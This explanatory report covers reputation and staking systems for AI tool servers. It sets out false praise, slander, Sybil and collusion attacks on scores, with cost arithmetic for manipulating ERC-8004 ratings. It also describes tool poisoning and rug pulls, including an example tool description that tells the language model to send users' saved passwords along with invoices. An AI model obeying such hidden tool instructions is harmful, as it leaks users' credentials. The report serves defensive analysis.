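# Staked reporting and reputation scores for AI tool servers: how far they resist false reports, collusion and gaming

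## What is reported about tool servers, and who gains from lying?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to take actions for its user. Most of those actions go through tools, which are functions that other software offers, such as web search, payment or file access. A tool server is a service that offers tools. The common standard for finding and calling them is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Anyone can publish a tool server, so agents now call servers that belong to people their users have never heard of. In response, several projects compute reputation scores from reports of how each server behaves. These scores depend on honest reports, but some of the people who send reports stand to gain or lose money depending on the score.

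There are many tool servers, and most are little known. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, counted 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Among those whose source code could be fetched, the median server had one star on GitHub, where developers share and endorse code.

### One call, from request to decision

Suppose a user asks an agent to deal with a supplier's invoice, and the agent can use a server with a tool named read_invoice. Under the tools specification of the Model Context Protocol, the client (the part of the agent's software that connects to the server) first requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and its expected inputs. The language model uses the description to decide whether the tool fits the job. The client then calls the tool by name, with the invoice as its argument, and gets back either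 a result ("total: 1,240 euros") or an error. According to the specification, a human should be able to refuse any call, but application makers choose how to arrange that.

The user learns little else about the server. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) divides a tool into its metadata, its internal logic and its return value. On a remote server, the internal logic runs on the operator's machine, so the user sees only the metadata and the return value. A local server is a package on the user's own computer, so the user can read its code, although *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, points out that some servers load further code while they run. Published source code is weak evidence about a remote server. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) explains that operators add their own configuration and wrappers, and that the version in production may differ from the published one.

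A reputation score is meant to fill this gap with other people's experience. Carroll (2026), in *Economic Accountability Layer for AI Agent Tool-Use Protocol Governance*, describes the whole process, from report to score, in a design from the vendor Percival Labs. The document is a specification, published to stop others from patenting the idea, and it contains no trial results. In a design of this kind, a reporter, often the client's own software, first makes an observation, such as that read_invoice answered in 1.8 seconds and its description matches last week's. The reporter records this in a structured message, attaches evidence such as timings or the two versions of a changed description, and signs it with a cryptographic key. The signature ties the message to a key but doesn't show that the message is true. A scorer then combines many such reports with other data and publishes a number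 for the server.

Before the next call the client looks up that number and applies its own rule to allow the call, warn the user or block it. Carroll's default thresholds depend on the risk of the tool:

- read-only lookups go ahead without a prompt above a score of 30
- writing data or opening files needs more than 60
- payments, email and shell commands need a human's approval or a score of at least 85
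- anything that touches credentials or system settings always goes to a human

A server with a score of 72 could therefore read the invoice without a prompt to the user, but the client would prompt the user if the server also offered a payment tool. Thresholds make even a few false reports valuable, because raising a server's score from 58 to 61 lets it open a file without a prompt.

### What a reporter can see

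Most of what a reporter can record has an innocent explanation as well as a guilty one.

| What the reporter records | What may be wrong | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The call fails or times out | The operator takes payment and gives nothing | The server has closed, or the reporter's own connection is bad |
| The response is unusually slow | Someone is intercepting traffic or exhausting the server | Heavy demand |
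| The tool's definition has changed | A rug pull: a harmless server turns harmful after acceptance | A routine update, or a login with different permissions |
| Authentication failures jump | Someone is trying out stolen credentials | Expired logins, or a new login system |
| The same input gives a new answer | The operator has swapped the code behind the tool | Live data, or a bug fix |

Changed definitions look like the firmest evidence on the list, since a reporter can show the old text beside the new. But reporters have to compare the versions themselves, because the specification only recommends that servers send a notice when their tool list changes, and a hostile operator can leave it out. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) demonstrated this on a test server. A tool's description changed between the first and second listing,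 after the user had approved it, with no signal to the client. The public registry doesn't help with the comparison either, since Kraishan found that none of its 72,606 version records contain tool definitions.

Innocent change is also very common. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared early and late versions of servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. Over twelve weeks, the share of remote servers that still worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%. Padilla confirmed 464 live servers in one test run in July 2026, and 41.6% of them had disappeared three days later. Kraishan found 370 servers that had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine migrations, but a hijacked server would look the same from outside, and nobody has established how many were hostile. If one in ten were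 hostile, a reporter who accused all 370 servers would falsely accuse 333 operators.

A false report here is one that its author knows is untrue, so a careless reporter who makes an honest mistake has not filed one. Scorers have trouble telling lies from mistakes because the two can produce identical messages.

A reporter can do better by sending the server inputs whose correct answers it already knows. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded tools' responses to a bank of test inputs while they trusted the tools, then compared later responses with the record. When they re-tested 59 real tools over eleven weeks, 7 gave different responses although their version numbers had not changed. But this method, like any outside observation, cannot detect a server that copies the user's data and still returns the right answer. The invoice server, for example, could send each invoice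 to the supplier's competitor and still pass every test. The method also misses a server that misbehaves only on inputs outside the test bank. In one of their experiments, two tools altered in this way passed every time.

Strangers cannot even list the tools on many servers. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried 179 remote addresses, reached 76, and found that 63 of those required a login before listing any tools. Padilla's figures seem to conflict with this, since 91.8% of the 414 servers tested had no OAuth, the usual web standard for granting access. The samples probably account for much of the difference. Most of Sohail's reachable servers were hosted by one company that requires a login for nearly everything, while Padilla searched the open internet through eleven sources. Sohail also dates the data to June 2025,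 a year before Padilla's. If a server requires a login, only account holders can report on it, and the operator decides who gets an account.

### Code scans and identity checks

A scan of the source code can find a fault before it harms anyone, which no record of past behaviour can do. However, scans raise many false alarms. When Kraishan checked a sample of findings by hand, 56% were real problems, and for command injection (where an attacker's input runs as a command on the server), only 17% were. Scans also miss faults. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) ran a scanner on nine deliberately vulnerable servers and it missed all seven that were in JavaScript, while monitoring of the running servers caught all seven. The scanner handled JavaScript poorly, so the result is evidence against that tool more than against scanning in general. A more basic limit is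 that a scan covers only the published code, and the operator may be running something else.

Identity checks establish who is at the other end of a connection. Metere (2026) notes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that a valid certificate for a malicious web address is still a valid certificate. OAuth shows that the user approved the access. Neither shows whether the server is trustworthy. Reputation scores still depend on identity, because a bad record has to be attached to a name and is of little use if the operator can drop that name.

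Behavioural scoring needs a running server to observe. Dominion Observatory's *State of MCP Runtime Trust 2026* (2026) claims that only 18 of the 22,561 servers in its index could be checked while running. This figure comes from a vendor and mostly reflects the makeup of the index, which consists largely of code repositories and packages for local use. Padilla confirmed 640 live servers the following month.

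### Who would lie

A server's operator has the most obvious motive to lie, because a better score brings more calls and, where calls cost money, more income. Operators gain from praise of their own servers and from accusations against rivals, and those who have misbehaved gain by disputing true reports against them.

An endorser vouches for a server, and in some designs stakes money that it can lose if the server misbehaves. A true accusation then hurts both the endorser and the operator, so both have reason to deny it. An operator or a competitor may be paying a reporter. If reports earn a fee or standing, a reporter may also send "all normal" without calling the server to check, because that takes less effort.

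On the client's side, a company that makes agent software may have its own tool servers to promote, and a user who wants a refund can claim that a successful call failed. The scorer could sell high scores or go easy on operators whose business it wants. A judge, meaning anyone who rules on a disputed report, can take a bribe or have an interest in one of the parties. One person can hold several of these roles at once under different keys.

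*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru) separates selfish attackers, who manipulate scores for their own benefit, from malicious ones, who want to damage others or the system itself. A fine can deter an attacker who wants profit, but one who wants to ruin a rival may be happy to pay it.

### The basic attacks

That survey, a Purdue University technical report, was written when the examples in use were eBay ratings and peer-to-peer file sharing. Its classes apply to tool servers with little change.

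The simplest kind of lie is false praise, which the survey calls self-promotion. The operator of the invoice server calls its own tool a thousand times and reports a thousand quick, correct answers. Requiring proof of each call does little to prevent this, because the calls really happened.

Reporters can also slander a server by accusing it falsely. For example, a rival might report that read_invoice has begun asking for bank passwords and attach an invented "new" description. Hoffman and colleagues describe a dilemma for whoever designs the score. A score that reacts slowly to negative reports makes honest operators safer from slander but gives dishonest ones longer to do harm. Reacting quickly has the opposite effects. Refusing negative reports altogether would end slander, but it would also leave honest reporters unable to contradict false praise.

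In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. The rival creates 300 keys with almost no effort and sends the accusation 300 times in slightly different words. Collusion involves separate parties. The operators of the invoice server and a translation server agree to praise each other, and because both are real businesses with real customers, a search for fake identities finds nothing. Scorers can look for groups that deal almost exclusively with one another, but according to the survey, finding such groups is computationally hard in general, and colluders who also serve honest customers are harder to detect this way.

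An operator can also escape a bad record by starting again under a new name, which the survey calls whitewashing. For example, if the invoice server's operator is caught leaking data, it can close the server and publish the same code as a new one. The operator gains from this whenever newcomers get better treatment than known offenders. In Carroll's design, servers without a score keep working as before, so a relaunched server is better off than one with a score of 20 unless the client adds a rule for newcomers. If two in five servers can vanish within three days, one more disappearance will not attract much notice.

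Attackers can combine all of these. In the survey's example, a group splits into two teams. One cheats while the other behaves well and raises the cheats' scores, and they swap roles when the cheats' reputation runs out. Hoffman and colleagues thought a perfect defence against coordinated attacks was an open problem. They also list attacks that disable the scoring system rather than change the scores, so that clients must decide without a score.

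### Stake, slashing and collateral

Most of these lies cost almost nothing to tell, and staked designs are meant to make them cost money. A stake is money that an operator, endorser or reporter commits in advance and can lose for misconduct. Slashing means taking some or all of that stake as a penalty. Collateral is the money a reporter puts at risk on a single accusation.

Suppose the invoice server's operator has staked $1,000 and an endorser has vouched for the server with $200. A reporter claims that the tool's description contains hidden instructions to the language model, and asks for a slash of 40%, or $400. Under Carroll's rules, the reporter must put up at least a tenth of that, $40, as collateral. If the judges uphold the claim, the operator loses $400 and the endorser loses 5% to 25% of the $200, or $10 to $50. If they reject it, the reporter stands to lose the $40. The collateral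 is separate from the reporter's stake, which must be in place before any report counts, even a routine one about a slow response.

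## What happens when reporting is free?

Reporting is almost free under ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries of AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared public ledger. The registries have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a design for authorising agents' payments. The standard calls every entry an agent, but an entry can list an MCP address among its services, so operators can register tool servers too.

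*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) first proposed that a server accepting a task would authorise the client to give feedback on it. This tied each report to an accepted task, although an operator could still have authorised fake clients of its own. The deployed contracts have no such step. Anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operator can file a report by paying only the network's transaction fee, without a stake, a registration or any earlier dealings with the agent. An owner can still praise their own server by using a second wallet (a key that holds funds and signs transactions).

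*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the registrations and reports on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. Fees are much lower on BSC and Base than on Ethereum.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid registration file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
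| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reporters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reports with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Median fee for one report | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reporters flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reports left after removal of flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The researchers set four conditions that an average rating must meet before anyone can trust it:

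- the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale
- a few hostile reports cannot move the average at will
- each report reflects a real interaction that others can verify
- moving a score costs more than the attacker can gain by it

They conclude that the registry, as it stands, meets none of them.

### Ratings on different scales

The contract stores each rating as a number with two free-text tags, and developers decide what the tags mean. The standard allows this so that one registry can hold star ratings, uptime percentages, response times and revenue in dollars. The getSummary function returns the plain mean of the ratings the caller selects.

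Honest reports can therefore badly distort a score. On Base, 764 values exceed 100, and 730 of those are revenue figures. Suppose the invoice server has ten ratings that average 80, and someone truthfully reports that it earned $1,640. The mean of all eleven numbers is about 222. Other honest reports lower the mean. Most reporters who use the tag "reachable" enter 1 for yes, so a caller who averages all the values counts a report that the server works as 1 out of 100.

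Callers can restrict the average to one tag, but this only helps if reporters use the tag in the same way. The 19 ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum have a median of 4, but the top quarter start at 86, which suggests that some reporters were marking out of 5 and others out of 100. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that gives each tag a unit, a range and a direction (whether higher is better), with one standard tag for an overall rating. The contract would reject values outside a tag's range. Some developers have already fixed the scale for their own users. Nuwa Protocol, for example, runs a modified version of the contracts that limits ratings to between 0 and 100.

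### One extreme rating, or many ordinary ones

The standard contract accepts values as large as 10^38, positive or negative. An attacker can therefore set an average to almost any number with a single report. If a server has n ratings with mean m, and the attacker wants the mean to become t, the extra rating x has to satisfy (nm + x) / (n + 1) = t. This gives

x = (n + 1)t − nm

The most-rated agent in the data has 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To bring that mean to zero with one more rating, the attacker needs x = (1,553 × 0) − (1,552 × 99.9), or about −155,045. The contract accepts this value. The agent's long record doesn't protect it, because the attacker only has to enter a number further below zero. An attacker can use the same formula to raise an unknown server to the top of the scale.

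Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 removes this attack, and the attacker then has to send many reports. The number k of ratings of 100 needed to raise the mean to t is

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t)

The invoice server has ten ratings averaging 80, so reaching 90 takes 10 × 10 / 10, or ten more ratings of 100. At the median fee on Base, those ten cost 2.7 cents in total. Lowering a score to the target takes n(m − t) / t ratings of zero. To bring the agent with 1,552 ratings just below 90, an attacker would need 171 zeros, which would cost 46 cents on Base or $9.41 on Ethereum. Near the top of the scale, lowering a score costs much less than raising it. If the invoice server had ten ratings averaging 95, one zero would take it to 86.4, below a threshold of 90.

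Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median (the middle value) or a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values. A single extreme report hardly moves a median. When the agent with 1,552 ratings receives one more, the median is the 777th of the 1,553 values in order, so a rating of −155,045 has no more effect than any other low rating.

The median fails when fake ratings outnumber honest ones. Suppose the invoice server's ten honest ratings are 76, 78, 79, 80, 80, 80, 81, 81, 82 and 83. Their mean and median are both 80. An attacker now adds ratings of 100:

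| Fake ratings of 100 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 9 | 89.5 | 83 |
| 10 | 90 | 91.5 |
| 11 | 90.5 | 100 |

Nine fake ratings move the median by three points and the mean by more than nine. With eleven, the honest ratings no longer affect the median, though they still affect the mean. The median is therefore the better choice only while honest reports are in the majority. A rated agent on Base has 4.3 reports on average, so five fake reports would typically be enough to outnumber the honest ones, and they would cost little more than a cent.

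The attacker may not need fake identities, because the registry lets one wallet rate the same agent repeatedly. One reporter on Base did so 1,181 times. Xiong and colleagues therefore also recommend limiting how much each reporter can contribute, which would force the attacker to open new wallets. A scorer could also discount reports from newcomers. If a new wallet's rating counted one tenth as much as an established reporter's, the attacker would need 100 ratings, each with a score of 100, to lift the invoice server's mean from 80 to 90. Those ratings would cost 27 cents in fees on Base. The discount would also reduce honest newcomers' influence by nine tenths.

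All these attacks assume that the caller counts everyone's ratings, which the standard warns against. The getSummary function requires the caller to supply a list of reporters whose ratings will be included. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.3.4*, the documentation for a programming library that connects to the registry, also says the list must not be empty, to avoid Sybil and spam attacks. An agent that listed ten reporters it had good reason to trust would be safe from ratings by strangers. But a caller can also meet the requirement by listing every reporter. Under the standard, specialised services are meant to work out which reporters deserve trust, but Xiong and colleagues found that this layer does not exist yet. They write that most applications do no filtering, though they give no count. Their results on manipulation therefore apply to the least careful use of the registry, which may or may not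 be the usual one.

### Reports without evidence

A reporter may attach a file that refers to a payment or a task, but the contract neither requires nor verifies it. On Ethereum, only 40 of 3,058 reports declared such evidence, and on BSC none did. The share of Ethereum reports without evidence is 98.7%, and it is still 95.4% even among those whose attached file the researchers could read. *AgentValve* cites these results as a reason not to rely directly on the registry's reputation signals.

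A report without evidence can still describe a real call. Xiong and colleagues tested this on Base by looking for the type of payment used by x402, a protocol that pays for web requests automatically, usually in stablecoins. Only 6.2% of reporters had ever sent such a payment, and the other 93.8% wrote 94.9% of the reports. This rules out an x402 payment from the reporter's own wallet in most cases, but the reporter could still have called a free tool or paid from another wallet. The test shows that nobody can confirm these reports, though many may still be true.

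A stronger reason for doubt is that many of the rated agents would have been hard to use from the registry alone. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no link to a registration file when the study ended, so a stranger who found such an agent's entry could not have learned what it did or how to call it. Only 4,495 of the rated agents had a valid file that declared a service. Some reporters may have reached the others another way, such as through a platform's own website, but that seems unlikely to explain thousands of them.

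Xiong and colleagues recommend that every report refer to an interaction that others can verify, such as a settled payment. If that is impractical at first, they suggest that the registry at least count reports with evidence separately from those without it. They also want a standard test of whether an agent is live, so that directories can hide placeholders.

### The price of a score

On each of the three networks, a single rating of 100 moves the median agent past a threshold of 90. The median cost of the attack is therefore one transaction fee, which is $0.0027 on Base. The researchers compare this fee with the x402 payments that agents on Base received, which had a median of $0.70, or 259 times the fee, and a mean of $16.74.

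The comparison shows that the fee is no obstacle, but it doesn't show that an attacker would make 259 times their money. The $0.70 is what the median agent had already earned, while an attacker gains only from the extra business that a better score brings. This median also covers only agents with at least one payment that the researchers could attribute to them. An agent's true income may well be higher, because many wallets belong to several agents and some payments pass through an escrow account. It could also be lower, because x402 payments look the same on the ledger as other authorised transfers, so some of the money may have nothing to do with the agent's services. The fee leaves out the cost of funding a new wallet, but none of these corrections would bring the two amounts close together.

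Because earnings are low, there has also been little to steal so far. If agents begin using scores to decide where to send large payments, the reward for an attack will grow while the fee stays the same. Xiong and colleagues suggest making more influential reports cost more, for example by requiring a stake that the reporter loses if the report is successfully disputed.

### Who is behind the wallets?

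To look for Sybil attacks, Xiong and colleagues traced the funding of each reporter's wallet. A new wallet needs some of the network's own currency to pay fees, so someone has to fund it. The researchers recorded each reporter's first funder, then that funder's first funder, and so on back to a root. They treated all reporters with the same root as one candidate group, even if they were on different networks. First funders could be ordinary wallets or wallets with some code attached, but not smart contracts.

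Wallets with the same first funder may have different owners. Cryptocurrency exchanges commonly pay out withdrawals from a few wallets of their own. If two strangers withdrew currency from the same exchange to new wallets, those wallets could have the same first funder, and this method would put them in one group. The paper and its appendices describe no step that removes exchange wallets. Tracing back to a root makes the problem worse, because long chains of unrelated transfers can begin at one exchange. A platform that gives every new user a little money for fees would produce the same pattern.

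The researchers make this kind of allowance for registrations. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses, and the researchers conclude that a platform can register and distribute identities without operating every agent. They are less careful with reporters. They refer to candidate groups when describing their method, but in the abstract they describe 73.5%, 59.2% and 90.6% of reporters as showing "coordinated Sybil behavior".

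How much this matters depends on the network. The researchers also examined what some of the groups did, and the evidence is strongest on BSC. One funder there links 20 wallets that wrote 21,863 reports, 74% of all the feedback on the network. These wallets gave a rating of 70 in 73% of their reports, reused the same tags, and sent 6,295 reports in their busiest 24 hours. An exchange's customers would not behave like this by chance. The ratings may not be false, since a monitoring company could honestly run 20 wallets, but they are clearly not 20 independent opinions.

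The clearest case on Base involves 80 wallets that one operator funded. Each gave ten agents a rating of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. But these wallets wrote only 800 reports, less than 1% of the total on Base. They also received their money through a smart contract, so the shared-funder method would have missed them. The method can therefore miss real Sybils as well as flag innocent users. The researchers describe repeated scores and tags in the largest groups on Base, but the individual cases they present cover very little of the 90.6%, which is the highest of the three figures and the least certain.

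The payment records add to the doubt. On Base, 770 reports declared proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them, or 92.6%, the same share as among reports without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that declared proof is worthless, since anyone can fill in the field. But in an appendix they trace 668 of these references to real payments into the escrow account of the Agent Commerce Protocol, a marketplace, so at least 611 reports were both flagged and linked to a real payment. Some of those reporters may have copied a reference from someone else's transaction, or paid themselves through the escrow. Others may be real customers whose wallets got their first money from the same source. The published figures aren't enough to separate these cases.

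### What the flagged reports did to scores

Removing the flagged reports leaves most rated agents on BSC and Base with no reports. The share left with none is 15.8% on Ethereum, 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base in the paper's abstract and an appendix, but 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4% in a table in the main text. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about who is a Sybil.

Some agents had both flagged and unflagged reports, and for these the researchers could compare scores. They took the original score and subtracted the score without the flagged reports. A positive result means that the flagged reports had raised the score, and a negative one that they had lowered it. (The paper's description of a median "inflation" on Ethereum "after removing Sybil feedback" can give the opposite impression.)

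| Median shift, in points | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | +7.0 | −10.3 | −9.0 |
| Appendix | +11.0 | −9.1 | −0.2 |

Flagged reports raised scores on Ethereum and lowered them on BSC. The two tables conflict on whether these reports had any real effect on Base.

The lower scores on BSC don't look like slander. The largest group there mostly gave ratings of 70, and 29,000 reports with a typical value between 70 and 80 will lower the score of any agent that other reporters rated at 90. The pattern on Ethereum looks more like self-promotion. Among rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, 81% had received flagged reports, against 26% of all rated agents. Where a comparison was possible, these reports had raised the median score by 15.9 points. We would expect this if operators were buying or writing their own praise, because they gain most from praising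 a server that people can call. Part of the gap could still come from the mixture of scales. If the unflagged reports include many "reachable" entries with a value of 1, the flagged ones will look high by comparison.

Xiong and colleagues recommend a default filter against Sybils, with a limit on the combined influence of wallets that share a funder. The limit would have reduced the influence of the group of 20 on BSC. It would also penalise honest users who fund their wallets from a popular exchange, unless someone maintains a list of exchange wallets to exempt. Attackers could then easily evade the limit by funding each wallet through a separate withdrawal from an exempt exchange. Xiong and colleagues also advise against carrying scores from one network to another until each network has better defences, because attackers could otherwise build false reputations on a cheap network and use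 them on the others.

### An open scorer outside the blockchain

Dominion Observatory, the vendor with the large index of tool servers, also takes reports without a stake, but keeps them in its own database. After its first eight days of monitoring, it published scores for 4,584 servers based on 5,846 recorded interactions, an average of 1.3 per server. Eight servers accounted for 5,563 of those interactions, which left 283 for the other 4,576. At least 4,293 servers, or 94% of the index, therefore received a score without any recorded interactions.

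The same eight servers were the only ones to score above 90. Dominion Observatory attributed their scores to consistent behaviour, narrow scope and structured data. But at least five of them come from the same developer as the scorer. Claude Marketplaces, a directory of tools, lists three of them and Dominion Observatory under one account name, and the same name appears in another directory, Smithery, on the pages for *sg-cpf-calculator-mcp* and *sg-finance-data-mcp*. All eight had between 691 and 705 interactions, or about one every 17 minutes, which looks more like automated tests on a timer than customer use. Developers naturally try out a monitoring system on their own servers first, and there is no sign that anyone invented the results. But the published ranking listed the developer's own servers as the most trustworthy of 4,584, with no mention of the connection.

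Dominion Observatory's *How Trust Scores Are Computed* explains the vendor's formula. Observed behaviour makes up 60% of a score and covers success rates, response times, errors and uptime over the past 30 days. The other 40% comes from static information, such as documentation and the presence of a code repository. A server with no calls could score at most 40 if it received nothing for behaviour, yet the average across the whole index was 53.9. The vendor must have either given unmeasured servers a default behaviour score or scaled their static score up to the full range, and the document describes neither.

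Every report from any agent counts towards the behaviour part. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose this part is just the percentage of successful calls. The invoice server has a static score of 50, and ten customers have reported seven successes and three failures. Its total is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 50, or 62. The operator then submits 90 reports of successful calls, without staking anything or paying a transaction fee. The success rate rises to 97% and the total to 78.2.

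Dominion Observatory has two relevant safeguards. The first labels each record by source, separating the vendor's own tests from agents' reports, which the vendor says prevents artificial traffic from inflating its baselines. But the label can't distinguish a customer's report from one that the operator sent through the same software. The second flags any report more than two standard deviations from the server's history or from the norm for its category. This would catch a sudden report of a 40-second delay. But if the operator's 90 reports make up most of the history, a success looks normal, and the flagged report may be the honest customer's complaint.

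The vendor has since addressed the problem of unmeasured servers. A directory listing from October 2026, *Dominion Observatory*, labels them "UNRATED", and its sample policy blocks any server that is unrated or scores below 70. An agent that follows this policy will no longer treat missing data as a mediocre record. But the policy also gives operators a target score, and under the earlier formula the invoice server's 90 free reports would have been enough to reach it.

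## How does a staked reporting system work?

In the design that Carroll published for Percival Labs in February 2026, a report has no weight unless its sender has a stake, so the invoice server's 90 free reports would not count. The design is a useful worked example because it combines staked reports, vouching, rival scorers and juries for MCP servers in one set of rules. But it is a vendor's proposal without trial results. Its scoring functions are secret, and it often gives a range or a minimum where a working system would need an exact number.

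Several scorers publish signed scores, each using its own formula, and each client chooses which scorers to trust. Randomly selected jurors decide on requests to slash a stake.

### How much of it exists

In April 2026, Percival Labs' product page, *Vouch*, listed a software kit, a public score lookup service and a first registered agent as live. Staking was still under construction and was to run on the Lightning Network, a system for fast Bitcoin payments. The company also planned to publish scores over Nostr, a decentralised messaging protocol, and let stakers vote on the rules.

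A month later, the instructions for Percival Labs' software kit, *@percival-labs/vouch-sdk*, included commands for staking money on an agent and withdrawing that money, but none for accusing anyone, slashing a stake or calling a jury. The released software also scores agents rather than tool servers. For example, the plugin *@percival-labs/openclaw-vouch* stops an agent from running shell commands until its score is high enough, and *@percival-labs/vouch-x402* checks an agent's score before a payment. A package directory showed 46 downloads of *openclaw-vouch* and 15 of *vouch-x402*.

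*Economic Bonds and Cryptographic Identity as Digital Institutions for AI Agent Governance* (Carroll, 2026) describes Percival Labs' design choices as "deployed, testable". That seems true of the identities and score lookups, but the product page still listed staking as unfinished two months later. *Research*, the company's list of its publications up to March 2026, contains no evaluation of the system. There is also no sign of an independent evaluation, and no public record of anyone losing money under these rules.

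### From a changed description to a penalty

In the invoice server example, the operator has staked $1,000 and an endorser $200. A client finds that the description of read_invoice no longer matches the copy it saved the day before. The new version contains an instruction for the language model to include the user's saved passwords whenever it sends an invoice. The client puts both versions and the times it received them into a message and signs it.

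The reporter's signature doesn't prove what the server sent, because servers deliver their tool definitions unsigned (*MCP-38*). A dishonest reporter could therefore invent the extra sentence, and a dishonest operator could deny a real one. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes signing tool definitions, which would let a juror check that both versions came from the same server. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a discussion document that anyone can submit and that has no standing as a standard. A hostile operator could decline to sign, so the scheme would help only if clients refused unsigned definitions.

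The reporter can file the evidence as a routine observation, which feeds into the server's score. Scorers give an observation more weight if the reporter has a high trust score or if other clients independently report the same change. The operator can answer with counter-evidence. Reporters' trust scores fall if they are consistently wrong. But a false observation costs them no money, because the stake is only an entry requirement and Carroll lists no offence for which a reporter would forfeit it.

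To cost the operator money, the reporter has to request a slash and choose its size. The rules set three ranges:

- 10–25% of the stake for a minor change to a definition without notice to users, or for failing to respond to a known vulnerability within 72 hours
- 25–50% for verified tool poisoning (hidden instructions in a tool's description), or for a slow response to a compromised software supply chain
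- up to the maximum for deliberate data theft, a malicious rug pull or a coordinated attack on client agents

The maximum for any single slash is 50%, so the worst offences have the same ceiling as tool poisoning.

Jurors might see the new sentence as poisoning or as a deliberate rug pull. The reporter calls it poisoning, asks for 40%, or $400, and puts up the minimum collateral of $40. A request for 10% would have required only $10. (Whether a tenth is enough to deter false accusations depends partly on how often juries get cases wrong.)

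The operator then has at least 48 hours to respond, perhaps with server logs or proof that someone had broken into its account. Two days is short for a one-person project whose owner is away for the weekend, but a longer wait would leave a possibly hostile server running longer. The rules don't suspend an accused server, so each client has to decide whether to keep using it.

Next, a jury decides the request by simple majority. Carroll doesn't say how large the jury is or how jurors qualify, both of which affect how easily someone could bribe jurors. The jury either executes or rejects the slash, so it apparently can't choose 20% when the reporter has asked for 40%.

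If the jury agrees, the operator loses 40% of its $1,000 stake, or $400. The endorser loses between 5% and 25% of the vouch, in proportion to the severity of the slash. Since slashes run from 10% to 50%, endorsers presumably lose at half the operator's rate, which here is 20% of $200, or $40.

The operator has seven days after the slash to appeal to a separately selected body. An operator who wins is refunded, but the rules don't specify where the money would come from or whether endorsers would be refunded too. Nobody can bring a second case over the same incident, though it is unclear whether leaving the password sentence in place would count as a new incident.

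*Economic Trust Staking as an Access Control Mechanism* (Carroll, 2026), published one day earlier, describes a related design for companies that sell access to AI models. In that design, the customers put up the stakes, and many of the same rules apply with different values.

| | Tool servers | Access to AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Time for evidence | At least 48 hours | 14 days |
| Votes needed to slash | Majority | 75% |
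| First offence | Slash possible | Warning and a lower score |
| Endorsers' loss | 5–25% | 25–100% |
| Where slashed money goes | Not stated | Part to whoever reported the misuse, part to a community fund, part destroyed |

Some of the differences may be deliberate. A shorter evidence period, for example, gives a hostile server less time to steal data while a jury waits. But neither document gives a reason for its numbers, and both describe their limits as impossible to change later. Carroll's *Economic Bonds* leaves open who should set the penalties.

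If none of the slashed $400 goes to the reporter, an honest reporter risks $40 and gains nothing by being right. If some of it does, reporters have a reason to look for faults but also to make accusations. Neither design sets aside money for users whose passwords leaked. If the system destroys part of the money straight away, it can't return that part after an appeal.

### Can the operator withdraw the stake in time?

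In Carroll's design, the operator authorises the system to take up to $1,000 from the operator's own wallet, so operators don't have to trust a company with their deposits. But unless something locks the money, an operator who expects to lose can empty the wallet during the 48 hours. The same $1,000 could also back several servers at once. Percival Labs was planning to use hold invoices, which are Lightning payments that lock money until the recipient claims or releases it. These would help, but they expire and would need regular renewal.

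The notice period for withdrawals leaves another gap. In the Percival Labs software kit, anyone who withdraws a stake from an agent must wait seven days. If the same rule applied to servers, the operator could give notice on a Monday, add the password sentence the following Sunday and take out the $1,000 the next day. Even if a reporter requested a slash that Sunday, the 48-hour evidence period would not end until Tuesday.

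If the evidence period lasted 14 days, as in the sister design, the operator could wait for the accusation before giving notice of withdrawal and still get its stake back a week before the vote. Freezing the stake as soon as an accusation arrives would prevent both escapes, but neither disclosure contains such a rule.

### How the score is put together

Carroll gives approximate weights for the five parts of a server's score.

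| Part of the score | Weight | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's stake | 30 | The amount, compared with other servers |
| Vouching | 25 | Endorsers' stakes, each scaled by the endorser's own trust score |
| Behavioural history | 20 | Uptime, consistency, anomalies and stable definitions |
| Provenance | 15 | Proof of who published the code, audits and response to vulnerabilities |
| Clients' reports | 10 | Observations, weighted by each reporter's trust score |

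Behavioural history also comes from clients' observations, so reporters influence 30 points in total, the same number as the operator's stake.

The exact formula is secret, but suppose it is a simple weighted sum in which each part gets a mark from 0 to 100:

score = 0.30 × stake + 0.25 × vouching + 0.20 × behaviour + 0.15 × provenance + 0.10 × reports

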